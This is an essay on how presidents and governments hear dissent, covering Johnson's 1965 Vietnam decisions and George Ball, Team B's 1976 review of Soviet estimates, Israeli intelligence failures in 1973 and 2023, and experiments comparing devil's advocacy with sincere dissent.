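Soon after Johnson became president in November 1963, John McCone, the director of central intelligence, recorded in a memorandum that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering", and that anyone who did not conform to policy should go. Pfiffner takes the quotation from Burke and Greenstein, who conclude that Johnson discouraged open exchange but did not end all disagreement.

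By early 1965 South Vietnam was losing to the communist guerrillas of the Viet Cong. On 27 January McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's special assistant for national security, asked the president for a "very private discussion" with him and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1965), he told Johnson that both men had lost faith in the existing policy. He wrote that Johnson could use more military force or negotiate to save what he could. Bundy and McNamara leaned towards force but wanted the alternatives "argued out before you" (quoted in The '60s at 50, *Wednesday, January 27, 1965*, 2015). Bundy was thus trying to be both an advocate and George's custodian-manager in the same memo.

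Johnson escalated the war before the debate he had asked for was complete. In February, Viet Cong attacks on American bases killed 32 Americans, and Johnson began bombing North Vietnam. The first combat battalions landed on 8 March. Logevall (2004), in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, counts 47,000 American troops in the country by mid-May. Johnson had sent them through a series of limited decisions, without first holding a full debate on whether to fight a large war.

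That debate seemed to come in July. Notes to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* list rival papers that Johnson's officials had just prepared for him.

| Official | What he proposed |
|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | Expand to 44 American and allied battalions |
| Dean Rusk, secretary of state | Stand by the commitment to South Vietnam, because other countries relied on American promises |
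| William Bundy, assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother | Hold at about 85,000 troops and see how they performed |
| George Ball, under secretary of state | Stop at 72,000 troops and negotiate a way out |

This was multiple advocacy only on paper. McGeorge Bundy was the official best placed to protect George Ball, the weakest advocate, but he advised Johnson against Ball's proposal before the discussion began. In his covering memo, Bundy guessed that the president would want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal", after which the discussion could move on to the choice between McNamara's plan and that of Bundy's brother.

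In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) admitted that the Viet Cong were winning and gave Johnson three choices: withdraw on the best terms available, continue with about 75,000 troops while the American position probably weakened, or expand substantially. The list resembled those George had warned about, which were padded with straw men. McNamara may have described the prospects honestly, but nobody who favoured withdrawal had written that option.

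The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records an exchange between Johnson and Ball later that month. When Johnson asked what else he could do, Ball said he should accept losses, let the South Vietnamese government fall apart and negotiate, although the communists would probably take over. Johnson wanted to discuss this fully, but Ball replied, "I have had my day in court." Johnson then said that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, even though Ball had sent him one in writing about three weeks earlier.

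Johnson called another meeting and heard Ball again. In the memoir passage *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he wrote that they had discussed Ball's approach at length, but Ball had not produced "a sufficiently convincing case or a viable alternative". Johnson shared Rusk's fear that communist governments would push further if the United States abandoned a commitment. At the end of July he approved another 50,000 troops and privately agreed to send 50,000 more by the end of the year.

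### George Ball's place in the room

Ball had been dissenting since the previous autumn. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum that questioned the assumptions behind American policy and compared four courses, including an air offensive and a political settlement. William Bundy remembered Johnson asking for it at a meeting on 3 October, but the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the memorandum reports that neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book mentions that meeting. Ball gave the memorandum to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, but Johnson did not read it until February 1965, when his aide Bill Moyers took it to him. William Bundy circulated his own 42-page paper that October, which did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

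In the LBJ Presidential Library's *George Ball -- Interview II* (2025), Ball recalled a meeting with Johnson on 21 April 1965 that considered a proposal for escalation. Ball offered to find an alternative, and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson helped to draft a plan for a political settlement inside South Vietnam. Ball was blunter in his paper of 1 July, which warned that nobody could assure Johnson of beating the Viet Cong, however many hundred thousand "white, foreign troops" he sent (quoted on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' educational site).

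Johnson therefore heard a sincere and well-argued case against the war. Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, explains in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) why it made so little difference. Ball was his main example of a domesticated dissenter. Once Ball expressed doubts, Thomson wrote, his colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak at each new step in the war. Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

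Ball meant what he said, unlike the devil's advocates George had criticised, but being labelled a devil's advocate let others treat his opinions as a role. He recalled in his memoirs that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard of Ball's opposition would not think the government was divided.

Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses influence, so he stays quiet on one issue to be useful on the next. If he resigns, he loses his remaining influence, and an American official, unlike a British minister, has no seat in the legislature to return to. Thomson felt this pressure himself. A senior colleague called him his "favorite dove", which he found flattering, and the White House employed doubters like him to reassure the war's critics. In 1965 he had to prepare a pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question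 mark to the title.

Specialists had even less influence than doubters. According to Thomson, as an issue became more sensitive and rose through the government, tired senior officials took it over and shut the specialists out, sometimes deciding that the papers were too secret for them to review. Their exclusion probably hurt Ball more than the teasing did. He was an under secretary arguing against his own boss, and he had no staff to produce figures for him, as Ridgway had in 1954.

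Ball was also outnumbered. In a 1969 interview, published by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), McGeorge Bundy said that to refuse escalation in 1965, Johnson would have had to side with Ball against Rusk, knowing that McNamara and Bundy were closer to Rusk. A president can do that, but he then has to work with three senior advisers whose advice he has rejected.

Ball's reputation has since risen. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) notes the praise he has received and argues that dissenters like him help to define the choices a president considers. Thomson allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before 1966. Nobody can test that, but William Bundy's middle way might have seemed like the softest option if Ball had not proposed a softer one.

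### Did Johnson lack good advice?

Burke and Greenstein's comparison suggests that better procedures would have helped Johnson. Logevall's research casts doubt on this because it shows that senior officials knew how poor their chances were. In June 1965 McNamara told the British politician Patrick Gordon Walker that nobody at the centre of American policy talked about winning. Johnson also knew that Richard Russell, Mike Mansfield and William Fulbright, three of the most respected Democrats in the Senate, had doubts about the war. Logevall thinks the July meetings resembled a charade, held so that the historical record would show Johnson agonising over a decision he had already made.

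Francis Bator, who served on Johnson's national security staff, offers a political explanation in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*. Johnson believed that if he backed away from Vietnam in 1965, Congress would never pass the Great Society, his programme of social reform. A president who believed this might choose a war he expected to go badly, even if his advisers described it accurately.

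Even so, a fair debate could have tested the belief. Logevall points out that in early 1965 large majorities of the public supported negotiations, and that Johnson could expect a long war to do him serious political harm. Vice President Hubert Humphrey made the same argument in a memo to Johnson that February, saying that the political risk of getting out would never be lower. Johnson had plenty of military information, but he responded to this challenge to his political reasoning by excluding Humphrey from discussions of Vietnam for about a year.

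The two crises also differed in ways unrelated to procedure. In 1954 a defeat would have been France's, and Eisenhower had no combat troops to rescue. Johnson had troops in the field and had inherited ten years of American promises. Eisenhower, a famous general, could also overrule an admiral on a military question more easily than Johnson could. With only two presidents to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their decisions came from the way they consulted their advisers.

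### Brzezinski as manager and advocate

In his 1988 doctoral thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens found that Jimmy Carter's first two years as president came close to George's scheme. He studied Carter's proposals for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, the war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of full relations with China, and the fall of the shah of Iran. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser throughout, was the custodian-manager, but he also had strong opinions, especially about the Soviet Union, that often put him at odds with Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state.

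Moens found that this did not always spoil the debate, although George would have expected it to. When a president's advisers broadly agree, a fair procedure gives him only one option, and Moens argued that the custodian can then help by joining the debate. He also thought George was too strict in forbidding the custodian to negotiate abroad or speak in public.

An advocate who manages a debate can still lose it, as Brzezinski did over the Horn of Africa. In early 1978, Soviet arms and Cuban troops were helping Ethiopia fight a Somali invasion, and Brzezinski wanted to send an aircraft carrier to the area as a warning. Vance and Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, argued against it. Carter heard all three and did not send the carrier.

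Multiple advocacy fared worse over Iran. As protests against the shah grew in late 1978, Brzezinski wanted to support him firmly, while the State Department's Iran specialists were losing confidence in him. Brzezinski opened a private channel to Tehran through Ardeshir Zahedi, the shah's ambassador in Washington. Carter had meanwhile brought in George Ball, by then a banker, to review the policy. Ball urged the shah to give up most of his power to a civilian government, and complained to Carter about the private channel. Carter did not take Ball's advice on the shah, who left Iran in January 1979.

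Moens concluded that the process broke down when its custodian, Brzezinski, stopped respecting the free flow of information and open participation. In his view, Brzezinski could state opinions without much harm as long as the other advisers could still see the evidence and reach the president. This rule is more practical than George's but harder to enforce, since an adviser left out of a discussion may not know it took place. Like George, Moens ended up relying on the president, who he thought should appoint people with a reasonable range of opinions and insist on hearing all their disagreements.

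### Scoring the process and the outcome

Researchers have also scored many decisions at once. The psychologist Irving Janis, who had made "groupthink" a common name for the false agreement of close-knit groups, worked with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth on *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987). They studied 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. From historical accounts, they noted which of seven faults each president and his advisers had shown:

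1. They overlooked important alternatives.
2. They overlooked important objectives.
3. They did not examine the main costs and risks of the choice they preferred.
4. They searched poorly for information.
5. They treated the information they had in a biased way.
6. They did not reconsider options they had rejected earlier.
7. They did not plan in detail for carrying out the decision, watching its results and coping if it failed.

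Outside experts separately rated each crisis for its effect on American interests and on international conflict. Crises with more faults tended to have worse outcomes, with correlations of 0.64 for American interests and 0.62 for conflict, which are strong for political history.

The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on only 19 cases. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.64 from 19 independent cases is compatible with a true figure between about 0.26 and 0.85. The cases were not fully independent, since one president and the same few advisers handled several of the crises, so they provide less evidence than 19 unrelated crises would.

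The scores also depend on the historical accounts. In 1989 David Welch used newer evidence to re-examine the Cuban missile crisis, a standard example of a good process, and argued that John F. Kennedy's group had shown several of the seven faults. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that Welch had made major errors. Since specialists disagree this much about one of the best-documented crises, the scores for less familiar ones are probably rough.

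Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow returned to the same 19 crises in 1996 to see what led to the faults. They found that leadership and the way a group worked mattered more than stress or lack of time. That is encouraging for George's scheme, since a president can change how he runs meetings more easily than he can slow a crisis. In their book *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), they again found that better processes go with better outcomes, this time in 39 cases from nine administrations.

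The book also examines George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Pfiffner writes that Bush overcame the serious reservations of his secretary of state, Colin Powell, much of the Army's officer corps and two of his father's closest advisers. As in 1965, the president could easily have found the objections.

### When agencies can check each other

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) uses data on many countries and detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States to explain why leaders start conflicts they go on to lose. It distinguishes three kinds of national security institutions.

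| Institutions | Who informs the leader | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies advise him and share information with each other | They may become strong enough to threaten him |
| Siloed | Agencies advise him but know little about each other's information | None can correct another's report |
| Fragmented | He keeps the agencies at a distance and relies on a small circle | He misses much of what they know |

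Jost finds that integrated institutions give leaders the best information and make miscalculation less likely. Suppose an army tells its leader that the enemy will collapse within a week. In an integrated system, the foreign ministry has seen the army's figures and can dispute them, and the generals write their report knowing this. In a siloed system, the foreign minister may meet the leader the same afternoon without knowing what the generals claimed.

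Leaders still often avoid having their agencies share information and meet regularly, because agencies that do so can also combine against them. A leader who fears a coup may prefer to keep them apart. Jost found that modern governments face the same tension as Charles V and Louis XIV, who divided counsel partly to stay in control. His results also suggest a weakness in Franklin Roosevelt's habit of collecting separate reports in private, which works while the leader compares the reports himself but leaves his agencies unable to compare them for him.

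The people a leader appoints also matter. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub assembled records of 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate the hawkishness (inclination to use force) of 1,134 decision-makers. Hawkish people gave more hawkish advice, and presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings.

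This is good evidence that advice affects what presidents decide. However, a president who already leans towards force in a particular crisis may invite more hawks to discuss it, and an estimate of his general leanings would not capture that. The finding also does not show whether the choices were wise, because confrontation is sometimes right. But it supports Moens's point about appointments, since even a scrupulous custodian will struggle to balance a debate in which nearly everyone leans the same way.

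### Does a good process cause good decisions?

People judge a decision by its result even when they should not. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and gave participants the same information about the risks but different outcomes. Participants rated the decision to operate as better when the patient survived.

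Herek, Janis and Huth guarded against this by having different people rate the process and the outcome. But whoever scored the process read accounts by historians who knew how the crisis had ended. Failure also produces more evidence of faults. Investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and officials publish memoirs explaining that they had objected, but few people search the files for such warnings after a success. A failed decision can therefore score worse than a successful one even if similar warnings were ignored in both cases.

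A careful president may also hold better debates and choose better policies without the debates affecting his choices. Suppose careful presidents make half of all decisions, use a good process 80% of the time, and succeed 70% of the time with either process. Careless presidents make the other half, use a good process 20% of the time, and succeed 40% of the time with either process. Careful presidents then make 80% of the decisions that follow a good process, so those decisions succeed 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of the time. Decisions that follow a poor process succeed 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% of the time. The difference is 18 percentage points, even though the process has no effect on success in this example.

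Difficult crises can create a similar illusion. A surprise attack leaves little time for debate and is also likely to end badly.

Comparing decisions by the same president removes some of these problems. Eisenhower held a broad debate in 1954 but kept the U-2 flights of 1960 among a few officials, and the later decision turned out much worse. Kennedy consulted more widely over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 than over the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. These pairs suggest that the process matters apart from the president's character. But writers picked these famous examples partly because they fit the argument, and Kennedy had learned a good deal in the eighteen months between his two decisions.

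A fairer test would have readers score papers written before anyone knew the outcome, with names and dates removed. This would be hard to do for Dien Bien Phu, because most qualified readers would recognise the case within a page. On current evidence, open debate probably helps presidents notice a bad plan, but there will be no reliable estimate of how often until enough cases have been tested this way.

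### Marco Rubio's two posts

The United States now has an arrangement close to the opposite of George's rule. In September 2026 Donald Trump formally made Marco Rubio his national security adviser, a post Rubio had held on an interim basis since May 2025 while also serving as secretary of state. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts at once before him. According to Townhall's *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (2026), Rubio will keep managing the National Security Council process and remain a direct line to the president.

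Rubio replaced Michael Waltz, who had mistakenly added a journalist to a private group chat about military plans in Yemen. Trump said at the time that when he had a problem he called Marco, who always solved it, according to 凤凰网's *鲁比奥，正式添新职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Hill. Correio Braziliense's *De rival a aliado* (2026) gives the case for the arrangement: it removes conflicts between the State Department and the Council's staff, and gives the administration one clear chain of command. The conflict between Vance and Brzezinski shows why that is appealing. I. M. Destler, who criticized George in 1972, also wanted senior State Department officials to lead policy.

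Critics first objected to Rubio's workload. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, said on CBS in May 2025 that he could not do both jobs well. Rubio has cited his two jobs as a reason he has no plans to run for president.

George would object that the two jobs conflict, even for someone with unlimited time. He wanted the custodian-manager to give up advocating policies, defending them in public and carrying them out, but a secretary of state does all three. If the State Department and the Pentagon disagree about a war, Rubio leads one side and also manages the procedure for deciding between them. In *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, a guide for incoming administrations, Burke also recommends an "honest broker" and considers involvement in operations the riskiest addition to the job.

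Rubio is probably a less dominant adviser than Correio Braziliense suggests when it expects every important decision on foreign relations to pass through him. The vice president and the secretary of defense can speak to Trump themselves, and in 2025 Trump's special envoy Steve Witkoff negotiated with Russia and Iran and reported to him directly. But separate conversations with the president resemble Jost's siloed system, in which advisers cannot check what the others have told him. The Council's staff is also less able to make up for this. In May 2025 CNN reported that the White House had put more than 100 Council officials on leave.

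Under Moens's looser rule, Rubio could have opinions and even conduct diplomacy, as long as contrary evidence still reached Trump. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it does, since the records that let Burke and Greenstein study 1954 and 1965 took decades to open. Rubio could hand the custodian's work to a deputy, but the deputy would have to correct an imbalance that favoured his own boss. Gerald Ford ended Kissinger's double role in November 1975 by giving the White House post to Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft. Burke cites Scowcroft's later service in that post under George H. W. Bush as an example of a more balanced process.

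## Rival intelligence assessments in the United States and Israel

Advisers who argue in front of a president usually start from the same intelligence reports, as Eisenhower's three Solarium teams did. Governments have tried to catch mistakes in such reports by having separate groups judge the same evidence. The United States did so in 1976, when a panel of outsiders known as Team B used the CIA's files to reassess Soviet nuclear strategy. Israel made rival assessments a permanent part of its intelligence system after a surprise attack in 1973, but in 2023 its agencies again misjudged an enemy that was about to attack.

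### How Team B came about

American intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 George Anderson, a retired admiral who chaired a board of outside intelligence advisers, told President Gerald Ford that the board thought these estimates had understated Soviet progress. He proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to examine the next estimate before going ahead. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated the proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, the future president George Bush, agreed to it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

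There were three B teams. Two studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B. The agencies' own analysts became known as Team A. The CIA memo *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists two generals and the young arms control official Paul Wolfowitz among those present, and notes that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official.

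Team B's members wrote in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were asked to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested, but not whether those aims might be less ambitious. They had twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

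### What the two sides claimed

Team B mainly criticized analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans, a mistake it called "mirror-imaging". Satellites and listening devices could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders wanted them for, so analysts had to make assumptions about motives. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they took Soviet missiles to be a deterrent. Team B relied more on Soviet history and military writing. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

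Team A was divided. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Raymond Garthoff, describes a three-way split in the estimate of December 1976. The main text stated that the Soviet Union was trying to be better placed than the United States if war came, but not whether Soviet leaders thought this goal was realistic. The State Department's analysts thought the leaders did not consider it realistic, while the armed services' analysts thought they did, a view close to Team B's.

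### What later evidence showed

Garthoff compared Team B's forecasts with what the Soviet Union went on to do. Some of them failed badly.

| Question | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly turn medium-range SS-20s into intercontinental missiles | They converted none |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviets would deploy them | They did not |
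| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold it back | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse than its numbers, because it would have led analysts to be alarmed whether or not they found a weapon. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect American submarines without using sound, but nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such systems in secret.

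Team B was right about some of the agencies' past mistakes. In 1966 the agencies had predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 800 and 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, and the true figure was 1,601. They had also put Soviet military spending in 1970 at about half of what a later source revealed, although they corrected that error before Team B reported. The CIA review *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* called Team B's charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic", but agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought.

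But the agencies were already shifting from underestimating Soviet forces to overestimating them. From 1978 to 1985, even the lowest figure in their yearly forecasts of Soviet warheads was too high, and from 1974 to 1986 they overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. In the late 1970s, therefore, both teams often overestimated. A president who averaged the two teams' forecasts would usually have been further from the truth than one who read only Team A's.

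Garthoff thought Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, and attributed the later errors about missile accuracy to Soviet tests that went better than expected. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write earlier estimates and negotiate the arms agreements that Team B distrusted. His own views have little bearing on a count of bombers, but more on the question of whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war, which he admits nobody can fully settle.

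### A panel picked for its views

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates, but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. It wanted future panels to represent a broad range of opinion. It also blamed the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the estimates already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

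Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that the board naturally chose people who disagreed with earlier estimates because it wanted to know why those estimates had been wrong. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two assessments without asking which was correct. Pipes believed he was supplying a view that the government had shut out. In the magazine article *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), he blamed American scientists for treating deterrence as the only rational use of nuclear weapons and for excluding those who disagreed.

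Moynihan's argument justifies a panel of critics, but not one drawn from only one side. If Bush had also asked a second group whether the estimates were too grim, he could have compared the two challenges and seen where the evidence was weakest. Garthoff similarly thought that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C". Moynihan also proposed a fair test: whose account best predicted and explained events. By that test, Team B's case was much stronger in 1976, when people mostly looked back at the underestimates of the 1960s, than ten years later.

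The two technical panels did better. The committee found real give-and-take in their discussions and thought they had clearly helped. The technical panels probably did better because both sides could examine test data on a missile's accuracy, whereas photographs could not show what Soviet leaders intended.

### The assumption that failed in October 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught most of its army unmobilised. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and threaten its air bases, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. Israelis still call this assumption "the conception".

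Aman based this view on good information that Egypt's leaders had once reasoned in this way. But late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. When Egyptian troops gathered by the Suez Canal the next autumn, Aman explained the buildup as an exercise. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in the south, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Aman's chief, Eli Zeira, was harder to doubt in October because he had been right in the spring of 1973, when he judged war unlikely and the army made costly preparations for one that did not come.

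A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, it found that Israel's leaders had received no assessment except Aman's. To create competition for this dominant adviser, the commission recommended stronger research at the Foreign Ministry and gave the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, a larger role in analysis. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis* adds that the commission proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, and that governments accepted the reforms reluctantly.

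Historians still argue about whether Aman deserves most of the blame. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, uses memoirs and declassified documents to reexamine how far politicians were responsible. If ministers had their own reasons for wanting to believe that Egypt would wait, more accurate reports from a second research department might not have changed their minds.

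### A unit whose job was to disagree

Aman also set up a small unit to argue against its own research division, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli research institute, the unit was meant to study the raw intelligence from a different angle and so reduce the risk of underestimating an enemy. American analysts had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes their attempts to make devil's advocates a regular part of intelligence work.

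The Israeli unit had several advantages over an official who plays the critic for one meeting. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, explains that experienced officers staffed it and its papers went directly to Aman's chief and to senior decision-makers. It could also write about a sudden change for the worse when nobody else expected one. Yosef Kuperwasser had run the research division that the unit criticised, so his respect for the unit is some evidence of its value. His respect may also suggest that the division had learned to tolerate the criticism.

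### 7 October 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. The heads of Aman and of the Shin Bet, the internal security service, had believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a war. According to the Jewish People Policy Institute's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight*, they therefore paid little attention to the public statements of Hamas's leaders.

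The army published summaries of its own investigations in February 2025. They showed that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault, which officers called "Jericho Wall", but had judged it beyond the group's abilities. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed these investigations. It found some of them inadequate and treated the handling of the plan as a central failure. By the end of 2025 the government had still not appointed a state commission like Agranat's, so much of what outsiders know comes from the army's own investigations. The army had little power to examine the ministers, so its findings contain little about them.

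At least two people inside Aman gave warnings. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes an email that a sergeant known as "V" sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack, saying it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel answered her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The head of the devil's advocate unit wrote two assessments in September 2023 arguing that Hamas's outlook had changed. By then his unit had shrunk to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

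The devil's advocate did his job, and Israel had several bodies that could have taken up his warning. They failed to correct the mistake for several reasons. The first is that few of them were watching Gaza. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry mainly dealt with other countries, which left Aman and the Shin Bet. Both saw a quiet border and Hamas's apparent interest in work permits and Qatari money. Hamas was deceiving both agencies and encouraging them to draw the same conclusion, so their errors were correlated.

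Aman also remained the most influential source of intelligence assessments. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) notes that every public commission to consider the question has worried that military intelligence crowds out other analysis, but that its past mistakes have not led to far-reaching reform. Foreign Ministry analysts may be free to disagree with Aman, but it has far more staff and controls much of the raw intelligence they would need.

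Israel's leaders had their own reasons to accept the assessment. For years they had tried to keep Gaza quiet with economic concessions, a policy that made sense only if Hamas valued those concessions. The Cipher Brief describes this belief as an article of faith among policymakers as well as senior defence officials. A president or prime minister who accepts a warning that contradicts such an assessment has to doubt his policy as well as his analysts.

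The head of the unit argued that Hamas's intentions had changed, while V had evidence that it was practising a particular plan. Each claim makes the other more believable. Someone who had read both warnings would have found it harder to dismiss V's fears as imaginary or the unit's papers as routine exercises in disagreement.

### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have tested appointed critics in the laboratory for decades. They usually give people a business problem and an expert's recommended plan, and compare ways of challenging the plan. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. The comparison group hears only the expert's recommendation. The Israeli unit mostly practises devil's advocacy, while Team B was closer to one half of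 a dialectical inquiry.

Individual studies gave conflicting results on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry was better. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the dispute by combining their results statistically. He published a broader meta-analysis a year later, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk looked back on more than twenty years of research and concluded that both techniques improve on unchallenged expert advice.

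These results compare an appointed critic with no critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth wanted to know whether an appointed critic is as useful as someone who really disagrees. She describes one of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

1. Each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should receive, and read the arguments of three other people. The experimenters had written all of these arguments in advance.
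2. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others agreed with her in favouring a low sum.
3. In one version, person B agreed as well. In the other versions, B argued for a high sum.
4. Some participants believed that this was B's true opinion. Others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.
5. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers classified them.

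*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in earlier work a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the new experiment, some groups knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was arguing, some knew that he did not, and some knew nothing about his real opinion. The researchers counted and graded the solutions that people produced. Sincere dissent did better than all three forms of devil's advocacy, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe his assigned argument, so asking a sincere critic to play a part may itself weaken his effect. Lyndon Johnson's colleagues treated George Ball in a similar way when they called him their devil's advocate.

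Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The findings also concern different outcomes, since Schwenk reviewed studies of how well people judged or decided, while Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions. A person can have more original thoughts without being right more often. The members of Team B were sincere, but that did not make their forecasts accurate.

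### Why a listener discounts an assigned critic

It may seem irrational to react differently to identical arguments, but a listener can learn something from the fact that a person objects at all. Suppose that when the agencies report that all is quiet, an enemy is in fact preparing an attack 5% of the time. An official who must object to every report will object whether there is danger or not, so his objection leaves the chance of an attack at 5%. Now suppose that a second official objects only when he is worried, which happens in 60% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. When he objects, the chance of an attack is

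(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

The second official's objection should make readers think an attack almost five times as likely, even before they read his reasons. The first official can change minds only through the evidence in his paper, and a busy minister who expects an objection every week may not read it closely. The head of the Israeli unit seems to have meant what he wrote in September 2023, but his readers could easily have taken it for the kind of thing his unit was assigned to write.

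Even the second official is wrong 76% of the times he objects. A government that mobilised its reserves each time would soon tire of him, as Israel's leaders tired of false alarms before October 1973. When his objection means a 24% chance of attack, the right response is often a smaller step, such as ordering more reconnaissance flights or keeping a few extra battalions near the border.

### From laboratory groups to governments

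Nemeth kept every word of the argument the same in her laboratory study, so she could attribute the difference to what people believed about the speaker. Historians can't isolate a cause this way, because they can't repeat September 2023 with a different head of the devil's advocate unit.

But her participants were strangers who spent a short time on a question that would not affect their careers. They had no policy to protect, and no enemy was feeding them false information. An experimenter also makes sure that everyone reads the dissenting argument, whereas a warning inside a large organisation may never reach the person who could act on it. A laboratory critic appears only once, but the Israeli unit had been disagreeing for about fifty years, long enough for colleagues to get used to it and for commanders to assign its staff elsewhere.

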